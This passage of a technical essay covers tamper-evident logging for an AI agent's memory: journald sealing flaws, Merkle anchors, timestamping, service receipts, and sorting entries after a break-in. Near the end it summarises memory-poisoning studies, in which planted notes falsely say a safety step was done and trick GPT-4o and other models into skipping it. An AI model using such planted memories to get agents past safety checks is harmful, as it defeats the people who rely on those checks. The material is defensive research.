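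Dörre and Ottenhues point out a related weakness in their 2023 preprint, *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*. An entry can carry two times, one from journald and one from the program that sent it. The default display showed the program's time, but verification checked only journald's, so an administrator could read a date that no check had confirmed. The "verbose", "export" and "json" formats show journald's own time.

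#### Two fixes, one of them partial

Dörre and Ottenhues reported the flaws in January 2023. In March the systemd developers replied that none of them was a security vulnerability, and then stopped answering. The researchers published their findings in June and submitted fixes in August. The developers merged the fix for old entries in October and the one for gaps in November, and released both in systemd 255 on 6 December. When Dörre and Ottenhues wrote their later paper, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities still listed all three flaws as "disputed". That paper doesn't report a merged fix for the indexes.

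The fix for gaps is weaker than the recommended one. Journald writes an extra seal, without changing the key, when an administrator stops it, for example to restart the machine. An epoch can then have several seals, and the verifier can't determine which should be the last. If journald stopped during the last full epoch before a break-in, an intruder can still remove the entries that followed the stop.

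#### A definition that includes the verifier

Both flaws made the log insecure but left the MAC secure, so they would not have shown up in Bellare and Yee's forgery game. An adversary wins that game by producing a valid tag for an earlier epoch. An intruder exploiting the first flaw uses the current epoch's key, which the game allows, and one exploiting the second deletes entries without changing the earlier tags.

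Dörre and Ottenhues therefore define security for the whole system. The adversary sends messages to the log, breaks in during epoch $i$, receives the signer's secrets and hands over a complete log $J^*$ in place of the genuine log $J$. It wins if

$$\mathrm{Vfy}(J^*, i-1) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Query}(J, i-1) \neq \mathrm{Query}(J^*, i-1)$$

$\mathrm{Vfy}$ is the verifier's verdict on everything up to the last finished epoch, and $\mathrm{Query}$ is what a reader then sees. The adversary wins if the verifier approves a log that reads differently from the real one because records were forged or deleted.

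They prove a corrected scheme secure under this definition. Each seal covers an epoch number, a running number and a flag that marks the last block of the epoch. The verifier requires one flagged block for every epoch, so it detects a deleted ending. Any other change that passes the checks must include a block from an epoch before the break-in that the signer never sealed, and the adversary could have forged that block only by breaking the MAC.

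The proof doesn't fully cover the software people run. The merged code has no such flag, and the model treats a log as a simple list, so it can't represent the flawed indexes. The model also assumes that entry times never go backwards. If a clock correction moves a real signer back into a finished epoch, the key it needs is gone. The sensible response is probably to close the log and start a new one.

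The flaws may have lasted so long partly because systemd's own tools were built to produce valid journal files. A verifier must handle any file an intruder might give it. To test that, Dörre and Ottenhues had to write their own software to produce invalid files.

### Before accepting such a system

1. Give a test signer a recognisable key and let it move on a few epochs. Then search the memory, the swap file, the disk, last night's backup and a snapshot for the old value.
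2. Restore the agent from a checkpoint and confirm that the signer doesn't reuse an old key.
3. Measure the longest delay between an event and its tag under the heaviest load you expect, and count the events that never get one.
4. Cut the power while the signer is writing, at least a few dozen times. Note how many entries disappear, and set the verifier to tolerate no more than that.
5. Give the verifier a log with an old entry under a recent key, one with a missing quiet epoch, one with its end cut off and one with an incomplete index. It should reject them all.
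6. With journald, use systemd 255 or later on both machines, and check that the time range the verifier reports covers the entries you intend to rely on.

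## Fixing the log's contents outside the host

An evolving key protects past entries only if the signer erased the keys that signed them. An anchor, which is a dated digest of the log stored on a machine outside the intruder's control, works even if the signer kept those keys. An intruder who holds every key the signer ever used still can't change the entries the digest covers without being noticed.

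Suppose the invoice agent's signer sends out a digest of its log every midnight. The anchor of 4 October covers entries 1 to 4. On 5 October the intruder changes the account number in entry 1 and re-signs the whole log. The digest of entries 1 to 4 no longer matches the anchor, and the verifier detects the mismatch when it compares them.

The last value of a hash chain could serve as the digest, but checking one old entry against it requires every entry that came later. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter.

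### A Merkle tree for four entries

A Merkle tree combines the entries' digests in pairs, as KES does with public keys, until a single digest remains, called the root. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, adapted it for logs that keep growing and called the result a history tree. For the four entries of the invoice agent's log, the signer computes

$$L_i = H(0, e_i), \quad P = H(1, L_1, L_2), \quad Q = H(1, L_3, L_4), \quad R_4 = H(1, P, Q)$$

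The 0 and the 1 distinguish entries from pairs of digests, so that nobody can pass off one as the other.

As a small example, suppose the digests of the four entries are 12, 47, 30 and 85, and a toy function combines two digests $x$ and $y$ into $10x + 7y$ modulo 101.

| Node | Covers | Calculation | Value modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ | entries 1 and 2 | $10 \times 12 + 7 \times 47 = 449$ | 45 |
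| $Q$ | entries 3 and 4 | $10 \times 30 + 7 \times 85 = 895$ | 87 |
| $R_4$ | all four entries | $10 \times 45 + 7 \times 87 = 1{,}059$ | 49 |

**Inclusion proof.** The firm wants to show its bank that entry 3, Dana's approval of €7,200, is in the log with root 49, without revealing the other entries. It gives the bank entry 3 and two numbers, 85 and 45. The bank hashes the entry to get 30, combines 30 with 85 to get 87, and combines 45 with 87 to get 49. If the firm had changed the amount and entry 3 had hashed to 31, the bank would have got 97 and then 18 instead of 49.

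**Consistency proof.** On 16 September the log had three entries. With 0 for the empty fourth place, the right half of the tree was $10 \times 30 = 300$, or 98, and the root was $10 \times 45 + 7 \times 98 = 1{,}136$, or 25. An accountant who wrote down 25 that day later receives the root 49 and wants to know if the new log continues the old one. The firm sends 45, 30 and 85. The accountant recomputes the old root from 45 and 30, and the new root from all three numbers. Both calculations use the same 45 and 30, so the first three entries haven't changed.

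Anyone can find other numbers that satisfy the toy function. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to.

The proofs stay short because each doubling of the log adds only one level to the tree. In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype proved that any one event was present with about 3 kilobytes, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. Crosby and Wallach also warn that the proofs are useless if nobody requests them, because a host that knows a particular root will never be checked can alter the entries under it.

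A history tree can also show that an excerpt is complete. Suppose the signer flags every entry that concerns Harlow Ltd, flags every node with a flagged entry below it, and includes the flags in the hashes. When Harlow asks for its entries, the firm sends entries 1, 3 and 4 in full. For entry 2, it sends only the digest and an indication that the entry is unflagged. Harlow can then confirm that no flagged entry is missing. As with Hartung's categories, this works only if the signer flagged the entries correctly when it wrote them.

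### What an anchor proves

An anchor proves that certain content existed by a certain time. If the root 49 is dated 4 October, entry 1 existed in its present form on that day. The anchor doesn't prove that the signer wrote the entry on 2 September, since an entry can contain any date. Comparing it with earlier anchors narrows down when an entry was added. If the anchor of 29 September covers three entries and that of 30 September covers four, entry 4 was added between the two. Each anchor must therefore state the number of entries, and the signer must send an anchor even on days when it writes nothing. An intruder who arrives on 5 October then can't add an entry dated 2 October, because the anchors of 2, 3 and 4 October all show a log of four entries.

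An anchor can't show that the signer was honest when it wrote, any more than an evolving key can.

The anchor also doesn't preserve the text. If the intruder deletes the log, the root proves that four entries existed but can't restore them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) points out this limit in its own design for anchoring agents' logs on a blockchain. The operator therefore also needs a copy of the entries outside the host. That copy can sit in ordinary, untrusted storage, because anyone can check it against the anchor.

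If the signer uses a static key, the anchor should cover each entry's signature as well as its text. After the key is stolen, a signature still counts as evidence if it can be shown to have existed before the theft.

### Another machine, or a timestamping authority

The cheapest place for an anchor is the log of another machine. Schneier and Kelsey described this in 1998 for machines that already keep logs under their scheme. Suppose the firm also runs an agent that books travel:

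1. The invoice agent's signer writes an entry that names the travel agent and gives the time.
2. It sends the travel agent's signer its current hash-chain value and the time.
3. The travel agent's signer compares the time with its own clock, records the value in its own log and replies with its own chain value. If the times disagree, it records an error.
4. The invoice agent's signer records the reply.

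Each log now contains a digest of the other. An intruder who rewrites entry 1 must also rewrite the travel agent's log, and then the log of every machine that has since exchanged values with it. Schneier and Kelsey had electronic wallets in mind, which trade with each other often but connect to a bank terminal only occasionally. The method adds only a few entries. But an intruder who has taken over one of a firm's machines may well take over another, and Harlow Ltd has little reason to trust either machine.

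A timestamping authority is an outside service that dates digests. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), known as RFC 3161, sets out the usual protocol. The signer sends only a digest, so the authority never sees the log. The authority returns a signed token containing the digest, the time and a serial number. It must use a trustworthy clock and a signing key that it uses only for timestamps.

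A timestamp token can include the accuracy of its time. If two tokens are each accurate to one second, they establish which came first only if their times are more than two seconds apart, unless the authority guarantees the order separately. A token doesn't identify who requested it, so the signer should sign its root first and then have the authority timestamp the signed root.

Readers have to trust the authority's clock and its key. Someone who stole that key could put a September date on a log forged in October. Sending every root to two unrelated authorities would make such backdating much harder.

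### Split views and witnesses

A host can also keep two logs and show them to different parties, which is called a split view. Suppose the firm shows its accountant a log in which Dana approved €7,200, and shows Harlow Ltd one in which she approved €5,200. Each log has its own root, and all the proofs within each log are valid. A timestamping authority doesn't prevent this, because it will date both roots without checking whether the logs agree.

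The readers can discover a split view by comparing roots. Crosby and Wallach suggest that they pass on the roots they receive and demand a consistency proof between any two. The firm can't supply one here, because the two roots cover different versions of entry 3. But the accountant and Harlow have to be in touch to compare roots, and they may not know of each other.

A witnessed transparency log makes this comparison a routine step. The log is a public Merkle tree to which people submit digests or signatures. Independent witnesses remember the last root they signed and sign a new one only after checking that it extends the old one. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. If there are five witnesses and readers require four signatures, any two groups of four share at least three members. The operator could therefore show readers two conflicting versions of the log only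 if at least three witnesses signed both.

The witnesses check the public log, not the firm's own log, so the firm could still submit two different roots for the same day. Both would be on public record, but to find them a reader would have to search for everything the firm had submitted, which isn't always possible. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, which announces a new version of a widely used public log for software signatures, says the operators have removed the log's search index.

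The new version also no longer returns signed timestamps. According to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, a guide for software contributors, the log now has witnessing built in, but anyone who needs a trusted time must get it from an RFC 3161 authority. A transparency log of this kind still shows that an entry is on record and that nobody has rewritten the record.

### Anchoring on a blockchain

A public blockchain dates each anchor and records it publicly. Many computers keep copies of the blockchain, and no single party can easily rewrite it. Bindschaedler and colleagues built their Agent Flight Recorder on one. For each action, it records what the agent proposed to do, which rules or people approved it, what ran and what changed. It links the events in a hash chain, groups them into epochs of, say, 100, and builds a Merkle tree over each epoch. If the recorder encrypts the events, each epoch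 has its own encryption key, but the same key signs every anchor.

If $M_t$ is the Merkle root of batch $t$, the recorder computes

$$R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1})$$

with 32 zero bytes in place of $R_{t-1}$ for the first batch. It sends $R_t$ to a small program on the blockchain, which stores it with a link to the previous root, the batch number, the sender's identity and the time. Each root depends on the one before, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. If the same sender submits two roots for one batch, the earlier one counts. An intruder who steals the sender's key can therefore anchor false batches from then on but can't replace an old one.

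#### Speed and cost

Most of the measurements come from synthetic workloads of up to 10,000 program-generated tool calls of eight kinds. The full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe both figures as overhead, but they include the 20 microseconds and 272 bytes that plain logging took in the same test, so the actual increase is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. They also replayed 38 events from a real coding agent, where the increase was about 14 microseconds. Closing a batch takes around 30 milliseconds, mostly to prepare and sign the blockchain transaction, and a production system could do this in the background. These delays would not noticeably slow an agent that waits seconds for a language model.

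To estimate the price, they sent 100 anchors to a test network, measured the computation each one used, and multiplied that by assumed fees. An anchor would cost about 0.23 cents on a layer-2 network, which processes transactions cheaply and settles them on Ethereum in bulk. With one anchor per batch of 100 events, anchoring 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on the layer-2 network and $6,885 directly on Ethereum. For the invoice agent, one anchor a day would cost 84 cents a year on the layer-2 network and about $2,500 on Ethereum. These figures are rough because fees change a lot.

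#### Detection

They also tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions for each type of attack and counted how often the verifier noticed:

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

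There were no false alarms. In the first three attacks, though, a careless intruder changes an event and leaves the later hashes unchanged. The hash chain missed only changes to the last event, because no later hash depended on it. A competent intruder would recompute the chain and rebuild the tree, which takes no secret, and the figures in both middle columns would presumably drop to zero.

The last row is closer to that situation. The experimenters recorded a second history with a separate recorder, so all its hashes were consistent. The verifier detected all ten cases with anchors and none without them. Detection with anchors is almost guaranteed here, since a different history has a different root. The test doesn't cover an intruder who cuts off entries that haven't been anchored yet, and Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting this requires copies outside the host.

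#### Is a blockchain necessary?

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a blockchain lets two organisations settle a dispute without agreeing beforehand on whom to trust. This seems somewhat overstated. Readers still have to learn from the operator which program and sender are the right ones, and they need the events and proofs, which aren't on the blockchain. Harlow Ltd might also accept a reputable timestamping authority after the dispute has begun. Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't test their system against such an authority, and they say an authority may be the better choice when the parties have agreed on one.

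| Place for the anchor | Whom readers must trust | Cost | Does it expose split views? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another machine's log | The operator of that machine, and its defences | A few extra entries | Only to readers of both logs |
| Timestamping authority | The authority's clock and key | One request per anchor | No |
| Witnessed transparency log | Enough of the witnesses, and often a timestamping authority | One submission per anchor, sometimes a timestamp too | Yes, if readers can find all the signer's submissions |
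| Public blockchain | That the network stays available and nobody rewrites it | About 0.23 cents on layer 2, $6.89 on Ethereum | Yes, if readers know the right sender |

An operator can combine several of these. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) seals each agent run with a signature, an RFC 3161 timestamp and an entry in a witnessed Merkle log, but notes that anyone with the signing key can still sign a false record. *aiAuthZ* keeps its audit log on a separate machine that the agent has no credentials for, so an intruder on the agent's host can't reach the log directly.

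### How many entries the last anchor leaves exposed

Anchors do nothing for entries written since the last one. If each batch has $N$ entries, the signer writes $r$ entries a second and an anchor takes $d$ seconds to reach safety, the largest number of exposed entries is

$$N + r\,d$$

The worst moment comes just before an anchor arrives, when its whole batch is still unprotected and the signer has already written $r\,d$ entries of the next. On average, about $N/2 + r\,d$ entries are exposed. For one entry a second and an assumed delay of 12 seconds, this gives:

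| Entries per batch | Exposed on average | Exposed at most | Layer-2 cost per 100,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 | 22 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 62 | 112 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | 512 | 1,012 | $0.23 |

With small batches, most of the exposure comes from the delay, so shrinking them further costs more and gains little.

Anchoring after a fixed number of entries works poorly for an agent that writes few of them. The invoice agent wrote four entries in September. At that rate, a batch of 100 would take about two years to fill, and until then an intruder could rewrite any entry in it. Such an agent should anchor at fixed time intervals or after every entry.

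An attacker can also lengthen the exposed stretch by cutting the network connection before breaking in. The Agent Flight Recorder lets the agent keep running without anchors while it is disconnected, and an operator with something to hide could delay anchors on purpose. A fixed schedule helps if someone outside the host notices late anchors. An agent that makes large payments could also stop making them until the overdue anchor has gone through.

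### Receipts from the service that the agent called

An anchor can't reveal that the signer recorded something false, but another party to the event may be able to. When the invoice agent pays Harlow Ltd, the bank also knows which account received the money. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service that an agent calls signs a receipt for the call:

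1. The agent presents an access token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The issuer of the token has signed it, so the agent can't substitute another key.
2. The bank carries out the request and writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and digests of the request and the reply.
3. The bank encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and submits it to a public transparency log.
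4. The owner later looks up the receipts that belong to the token, checks the log's proof and the bank's signature, and decrypts them.

An intruder on the agent's host has none of the bank's keys, so they can't forge a receipt. If entry 4 shows a payment to the account ending 4417 and the request in the log doesn't match the digest in the bank's receipt, the firm knows one of the two records is wrong. In Figuera's measurements, a receipt took up 467 bytes and was created in about 0.45 milliseconds, not counting the time to submit it to a public log.

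#### Judging a stolen key by recorded time

The bank's own key may be stolen too, and the thief could put any date in a forged receipt. Once the bank revokes the key, Sello therefore ignores that date and uses the time at which the transparency log recorded the receipt. The bank publishes a revocation time, and owners reject any receipt from that key logged at or after that time. Receipts logged earlier remain valid.

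Figuera presents this as new, to his knowledge, among transparency logs in use and protocols for agents' receipts, though the principle is at least 25 years old. RFC 3161 gives as an example the use of a timestamp to show that a signature existed before its certificate was revoked, so that the signature can still be accepted. In *Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities*, Pinkas turned this into two conditions for checking old signatures: the timestamp must predate the certificate's expiry and any revocation.

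Existing transparency logs also come close. Sigstore issues short-lived certificates, and its software checks that a time recorded by the log or a timestamping authority falls within the certificate's validity period. This check covers expiry, not revocation, so Figuera's narrow claim may be correct, but the remaining step is small. Sello's reference log is Rekor, whose new version no longer supplies signed times. On that version, Sello would have to get its timestamps from an RFC 3161 timestamping authority.

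#### Forgeries before the revocation time

Let $t_{\text{break}}$ be the moment the thief gets the bank's key, $t_{\text{rev}}$ the published revocation time and $t_{\text{log}}$ the time at which the log recorded a receipt. Owners accept the receipt if $t_{\text{log}} < t_{\text{rev}}$, so they also accept every forgery for which

$$t_{\text{break}} \le t_{\text{log}} < t_{\text{rev}}$$

Suppose a thief steals the key on 5 October, and the bank discovers the theft on 9 October and publishes that date as the revocation time. A forged receipt that the log recorded on 7 October then passes. Figuera acknowledges this gap. To close it, the bank must set the revocation time no later than the theft. It usually won't know exactly when the theft happened, so it should choose the earliest possible time.

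That choice also invalidates genuine receipts. If the thief could have had the key from 1 October, owners must reject everything the log recorded from that date. This includes receipts that the bank signed on 30 September but submitted in the background, if they reached the log after midnight. Owners can also accept forgeries for up to 24 hours after the bank publishes the revocation, because they may still be using an old copy of the key list.

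#### What Sello can't detect

A valid receipt shows that the bank signed it, but the owner can't tell from it whether other receipts are missing. A log operator that holds 20 matching receipts can return only 10, and all 10 will pass every check. Figuera suggests submitting receipts to several logs, downloading a whole log, or having the log sign a statement that its answer is complete. The first version of Sello requires none of these. It also produces no receipt if the agent acts without calling a participating service.

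A service can also collude with the agent's operator and sign a false receipt. If the action involved other services, their receipts may contradict the false one. Otherwise, the owner has no other receipt to compare it with.

The most immediate obstacle is adoption. Figuera estimates that no service issues these receipts in 2026, and sees no reason for one to start unless regulators require receipts, payment systems depend on them or customers pay more for them. An operator can start anchoring its own log today, but Sello needs every bank and supplier the agent deals with to cooperate.

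### Static key with anchors, evolving key, or both

Suppose the invoice agent's signer sends an anchor every midnight, or replaces its key every minute, or does both. An intruder breaks in at 10:07:40 on 5 October. The table shows how far back someone could rewrite the log unnoticed under different circumstances:

| Circumstances | Static key and anchors | Evolving key alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
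| Everything worked as planned | To midnight | To 10:07:00 | To 10:07:00 |
| The intruder finds the key of 20 September in a backup | To midnight | To 20 September | To midnight |
| No anchor has gone out since 28 September | To 28 September | To 10:07:00 | To 10:07:00 |
| The scheme uses MACs, and the intruder also has the verifier's first key | To midnight | To the start of the log | To midnight |
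| The firm kept its first key and rewrites its own log | To midnight | To the start of the log | To midnight |

Schneier and Kelsey called their evolving key "strictly more powerful" than regularly sending the log to a timestamping server. They argued that it also lets the verifier reveal selected entries and reduces the damage an attacker can do by blocking the connection. Both advantages are real, but the evolving key is not strictly more powerful, because a timestamped root stays fixed whoever holds the keys, as the last two rows show.

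One method fails if an old key survives, and the other fails if an anchor doesn't arrive. When both are used, an intruder needs both failures to rewrite September's records. Using both makes the signer more complicated and gives the verifier more checks that could be implemented incorrectly, as happened with journald.

An agent that is nearly always online can use a static key and send an anchor every few seconds, which exposes less than a minute of entries and needs only standard signatures and timestamps. An agent that works offline for days can't send anchors, so it has to rely on an evolving key until it reconnects. The invoice agent could anchor after every entry and again each midnight with little overhead. It would then need the evolving key mainly on days when the network is down.

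## After a break-in: deciding which entries to keep

When an operator discovers a break-in, every tag in the log may still be valid. Before the agent uses its memory again, the operator has to work out which entries the intruder could have changed.

Suppose that by the following March the small firm has grown, and its invoice agent writes 60 entries an hour, one a minute. On 3 March it starts work at 09:00. At 17:00 the firm notices that someone has been copying customer files from the host, and it disconnects the machine. It can then sort the log in five steps:

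1. Copy the log to a verifier that the intruder has never controlled. Fetch the anchors and any outside copies of the entries directly from where they are kept, because the host could supply false ones.
2. Check every tag, sequence number, epoch marker and anchor, and check that each entry's date falls within the epoch of its key.
3. Find the earliest and latest possible times of the break-in, using only records that the intruder couldn't edit.
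4. Put each entry that passed the checks into one of three classes: beyond the intruder's reach, uncertain, or within reach.
5. Look for outside evidence about the most important entries in the last two classes, and find out which later memories the agent derived from them.

The verification software should also come from a clean source, since an intruder may have replaced the copy on the host. It's worth having a timestamping authority date a digest of the copied log at the start, so that the firm can later show it didn't edit the copy during the investigation.

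An entry that fails the second step has been damaged, deliberately or by accident, and an outside copy may supply the original. Forgeries made with the stolen key also pass this step, so investigators have to use the break-in time to separate them from the genuine entries.

### Bounding the break-in time

Copying a 32-byte key takes an instant and may leave no trace, so investigators seldom learn exactly when a break-in happened. They usually find the latest time it could have happened and the earliest time it probably did.

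The firm's firewall is a separate device that the intruder didn't reach. Its records show that at 16:05 the host began sending customer files to an unknown server, so the intruder was in control by then. The first incoming connection that nobody at the firm can explain began at 13:20. The break-in therefore happened between 13:20 and 16:05.

The latest time is more reliable than the earliest because it is based on something the intruder visibly did. The earliest time is based on finding nothing suspicious before 13:20, and the intruder may have come in another way, such as through an add-on that the firm installed in February. A mistake in the earliest time is also more harmful. If the firm sets it too late, the agent will trust forged entries, whereas setting it too early only discards some genuine ones.

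If the firewall's clock and the signer's may differ by two minutes, the earliest time becomes 13:18. With five-minute epochs, the firm could then rely only on entries up to 13:15.

The firm can't safely use the log itself to narrow the interval. Suppose the log contained ordinary payments all afternoon and then, at 15:10, a warning about an unfamiliar login. The firm might conclude that the intruder arrived at 15:10 and that everything earlier is safe. But an intruder who arrived at 13:30 would have held the key for 15:10 and could have written the warning to make the firm trust the forgeries made before it. The firm can't know whether the warning is genuine without already knowing when the intruder arrived.

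An invalid tag doesn't reliably show when the intruder broke in. An invalid tag on an entry from 14:10 suggests that someone without that epoch's key changed the entry, and so broke in after that epoch. But an intruder who had the key could have damaged the tag on purpose to make the break-in look later.

If the signer uses an evolving key, the warning could make the latest possible time of the break-in earlier. If the warning is genuine and correct, the intruder was there at 15:10. If it is forged, the forger held the key for the epoch from 15:10 to 15:15 and had broken in before that epoch ended. So unless the warning was a false alarm about a harmless login, the break-in happened by 15:15. This moves some entries from the uncertain class to the class within the intruder's reach, but it doesn't rescue any. With a static key, the firm couldn't draw this conclusion, because someone who broke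 in at 16:00 could have added a warning dated 15:10.

### Sorting one day's entries

Suppose the log contains no such warning, so the interval stays at 13:20 to 16:05. The signer's keys change every five minutes, and anchors go out every hour on the hour. For each entry, the firm needs to know the time $p$ after which a newly arrived intruder could no longer change it unnoticed:

- With an evolving key, $p$ is the end of the entry's epoch.
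- With a static key and anchors, $p$ is the time of the next anchor.
- With a static key alone, there is no such time.

Let $a$ be the earliest possible break-in time and $b$ the latest. An entry is beyond the intruder's reach if $p \le a$, uncertain if $a < p < b$, and within reach if $p \ge b$ or if $p$ doesn't exist. The 480 entries that the agent wrote between 09:00 and 17:00 divide as follows:

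| Scheme | Beyond reach | Uncertain | Within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving key | 260, up to 13:20 | 160 | 60 |
| Static key with anchors | 240, up to 13:00 | 180 | 60 |
| Static key alone | 0 | 0 | 480 |

The evolving key protects every entry up to 13:20, because the signer erased the last of the keys for those entries just as the interval began. The static key protects no entries by itself, so its entries are safe only up to the last anchor before the interval, at 13:00. An intruder who arrived at 13:20 could have rewritten the 20 entries made since 13:00 and had the false versions anchored at 14:00.

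If the signer uses both an evolving key and anchors, the earlier of the two times applies to each entry. Here that is always the end of the epoch, so the anchors matter only if an old key has survived.

### The chance that an uncertain entry was out of reach

For example, an entry from 14:32 reads, "Dana confirmed that Harlow Ltd now uses the account ending 9023". Its epoch ended at 14:35, and the next anchor went out at 15:00. If the intruder arrived after 14:35, they couldn't have written or altered this entry.

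If every minute of the interval is an equally likely break-in time, the chance that an entry was out of reach is

$$P = \frac{b - p}{b - a}$$

With the evolving key, 90 of the 165 minutes come after 14:35, so the chance is $90/165 = 0.55$. With a static key and anchors, only the 65 minutes after 15:00 count, so the chance is $65/165 = 0.39$. The chance is 0 with a static key alone.

By the same calculation, an average of 80 of the 160 uncertain entries are out of reach under the evolving key, and about 71 of the 180 under the static key with anchors, but the firm can't tell which ones.

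T1T's *Signature validation*, a vendor's guide to electronic signatures, treats signatures under a revoked certificate in a similar way. If nobody can establish whether a signature was made before or after the revocation, the verifier can't call it either valid or invalid.

The firm can adjust the equal weighting of minutes if it has evidence about when the break-in happened. Suppose the mail provider's records show a wave of malicious attachments arriving after 15:05, so the firm judges each minute of the last hour twice as likely as each earlier minute. The chance for the entry from 14:32 then rises to 0.67 with the evolving key and to 0.56 with the static key and anchors.

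The chances for different entries can't simply be multiplied, because they all depend on the same break-in time. An entry from the next epoch has a 0.52 chance of having been out of the intruder's reach. An intruder who arrived after 14:40 was too late to reach either epoch, so the chance that both entries were out of reach is also 0.52. Multiplying 0.55 by 0.52 would give 0.29, which is too low.

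### From "within reach" to "forged"

An intruder who could have changed an entry may have had no reason to. Someone who wants to redirect payments will want to change account numbers and approvals, and perhaps entries that reveal the break-in, but probably not a note that the printer is out of toner.

Let $r$ be the chance that the intruder could have forged an entry, and $f$ the chance that they did so if they could. The chance that the entry is forged is then $r \times f$. The firm has to estimate $f$ from what the intruder seems to have wanted. In the table below, $f$ is 2 per cent for the toner entry and 50 per cent for the entry on Harlow's new account, though both date from 14:32.

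| Scheme | Chance of having been within reach | Toner note forged | Account change forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving key | 0.45 | 0.9% | 23% |
| Static key with anchors | 0.61 | 1.2% | 30% |
| Static key alone | 1 | 2% | 50% |

Independent evidence can change these figures a lot. Suppose Dana normally confirms such changes by email, and the mail provider keeps its own records. The firm estimates a 95 per cent chance of finding a matching email if the entry is genuine and a 5 per cent chance if it is forged, so a match is 19 times as likely for a genuine entry as for a forged one.

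With the evolving key, the odds that the entry is genuine start at 77 to 23, or 3.4 to 1. Finding the email multiplies them by 19, which gives about 65 to 1, or a 98 per cent chance that the entry is genuine. If there is no email, the firm divides by 19 instead, and the chance falls to about 15 per cent. (Asking Dana would be quicker still.)

The evidence has to be independent of the host. Three more entries that mention the account ending 9023 add little evidence if they were logged the same afternoon, because an intruder who forged one could have forged the others.

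A payment agent needs a rule for acting on an entry that is 77 per cent likely to be genuine. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes one for memories from untrusted sources such as web pages. The agent may read such a memory, but it may base a payment or another consequential action on it only if at least two independent trusted sources support the value, such as an internal registry and a confirmation from the bank, or if the user gives a fresh authorisation. That authorisation works only once and covers a particular action, including the account and the amount, so an intruder can't swap the account after the user has agreed.

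The same rule seems suitable for uncertain entries after a break-in, as long as neither source is on the compromised host. It is also less wasteful than blocking every such entry. When Louck removed the option of supporting a memory with trusted sources, attacks still failed, but the success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 96 to 77 per cent.

### When the writer was hijacked before the break-in

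The sorting so far shows only whether the intruder could have used the signing key. Suppose the firm discovers that a hijacked add-on had been writing to the agent's memory since January. The signer tagged those entries as usual. Most of them date from well before 13:20, so they count as beyond the intruder's reach, but some may still be false.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (August 2026) tests this situation. The attacker controls a component with permission to write memories and plants notes claiming that the agent has already carried out a safety step. There were three tasks:

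- inserting a medical record, where the agent should first validate the source
- answering a question, where it should verify a claim
- completing a purchase, where it should ask the user to confirm

An attack counted as successful if the agent performed the step with a clean memory but skipped it with a poisoned one. Some of the planted notes were blunt. Others used ordinary language, such as a remark that a source "has been processed previously". For these reworded notes, each model went through 300 trials per defence:

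| Defence | GPT-4o fooled | GPT-4o-mini fooled | Llama-3.1-8B fooled | Legitimate skips still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99% | 44% | 99–100% |
| Filter for suspicious phrases | 99% | 99% | 43% | 66–67% |
| Filter for unusual entries | 85% | 85% | 43% | 100% |
| Signatures | 99% | 99% | 44% | 98–100% |
| Repeat the safety step every time | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Record of executed steps | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99–100% |

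Signatures made practically no difference because the hijacked component was an authorised writer. The paper's text gives the attacks a success rate of 99 to 100 per cent against signatures on every model, which contradicts its own figure of 44 per cent for Llama. But the attacks succeeded just as often on Llama with no defence, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion.

The defence in the last row keeps a separate ledger of the safety steps that the agent has actually carried out. It works like this:

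1. When a step runs, the trusted code that ran it adds an event to the ledger, naming the step and its subject. An HMAC chain links the events.
2. When the agent later proposes to skip a step, the software checks the whole chain and looks for an event with the same step and subject.
3. If it finds one, the agent may skip the step. Otherwise the software makes the agent carry it out.

The second step must check both the subject and the chain. A simpler version that ignored them let the agent skip validating one source because it had validated another, and accepted an event that an attacker had written without the key. With 1,000 events, the full check took about 1.5 milliseconds, compared with about 1.2 seconds for one call to the language model.

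The zeros in the table result largely from the design, because the software overrules any skip by the model that lacks a matching event. They apply only to decisions the operator has chosen to guard. An event also permits skipping indefinitely, so a source the agent validated in January would still count as validated in March, even if its contents had changed.

After a break-in, the firm can use such a ledger to check memories that describe an action, including those the intruder couldn't have tampered with. If an entry from January describes the agent verifying Harlow's account and the ledger has no such event, the firm should distrust the entry. The ledger can't verify a memory that only states a fact, such as an account number, so the firm needs outside evidence for it, such as the bank's records.

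The ledger uses one static HMAC key, and *Proof-of-Execution Memory* acknowledges that the guarantee fails if an attacker gets it. The intruder of 3 March could therefore have added a validation dated January. An evolving key would prevent this, but the design would have to change. The agent's host checks old events every time the agent tries to skip a step, and it couldn't do so after erasing their MAC keys. The operator would have to move the check to another machine or use a forward-secure signature with a public key.

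### Summaries written from older entries

An agent derives many of its memory entries from other entries. Suppose that at 15:20 the invoice agent summarised what it knew about Harlow Ltd, using entries from 10:05 and 11:40. The intruder could not have forged either source, but may have been able to forge the summary. With the evolving key, the chance that the summary was safe from forgery is only $40/165$, or 0.24. Sound sources don't make the summary trustworthy, because an intruder could have written anything into it.

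The firm can discard the summary without deciding whether to believe it. The agent can then write a new one from the two older entries, provided the firm knows which entries they were.

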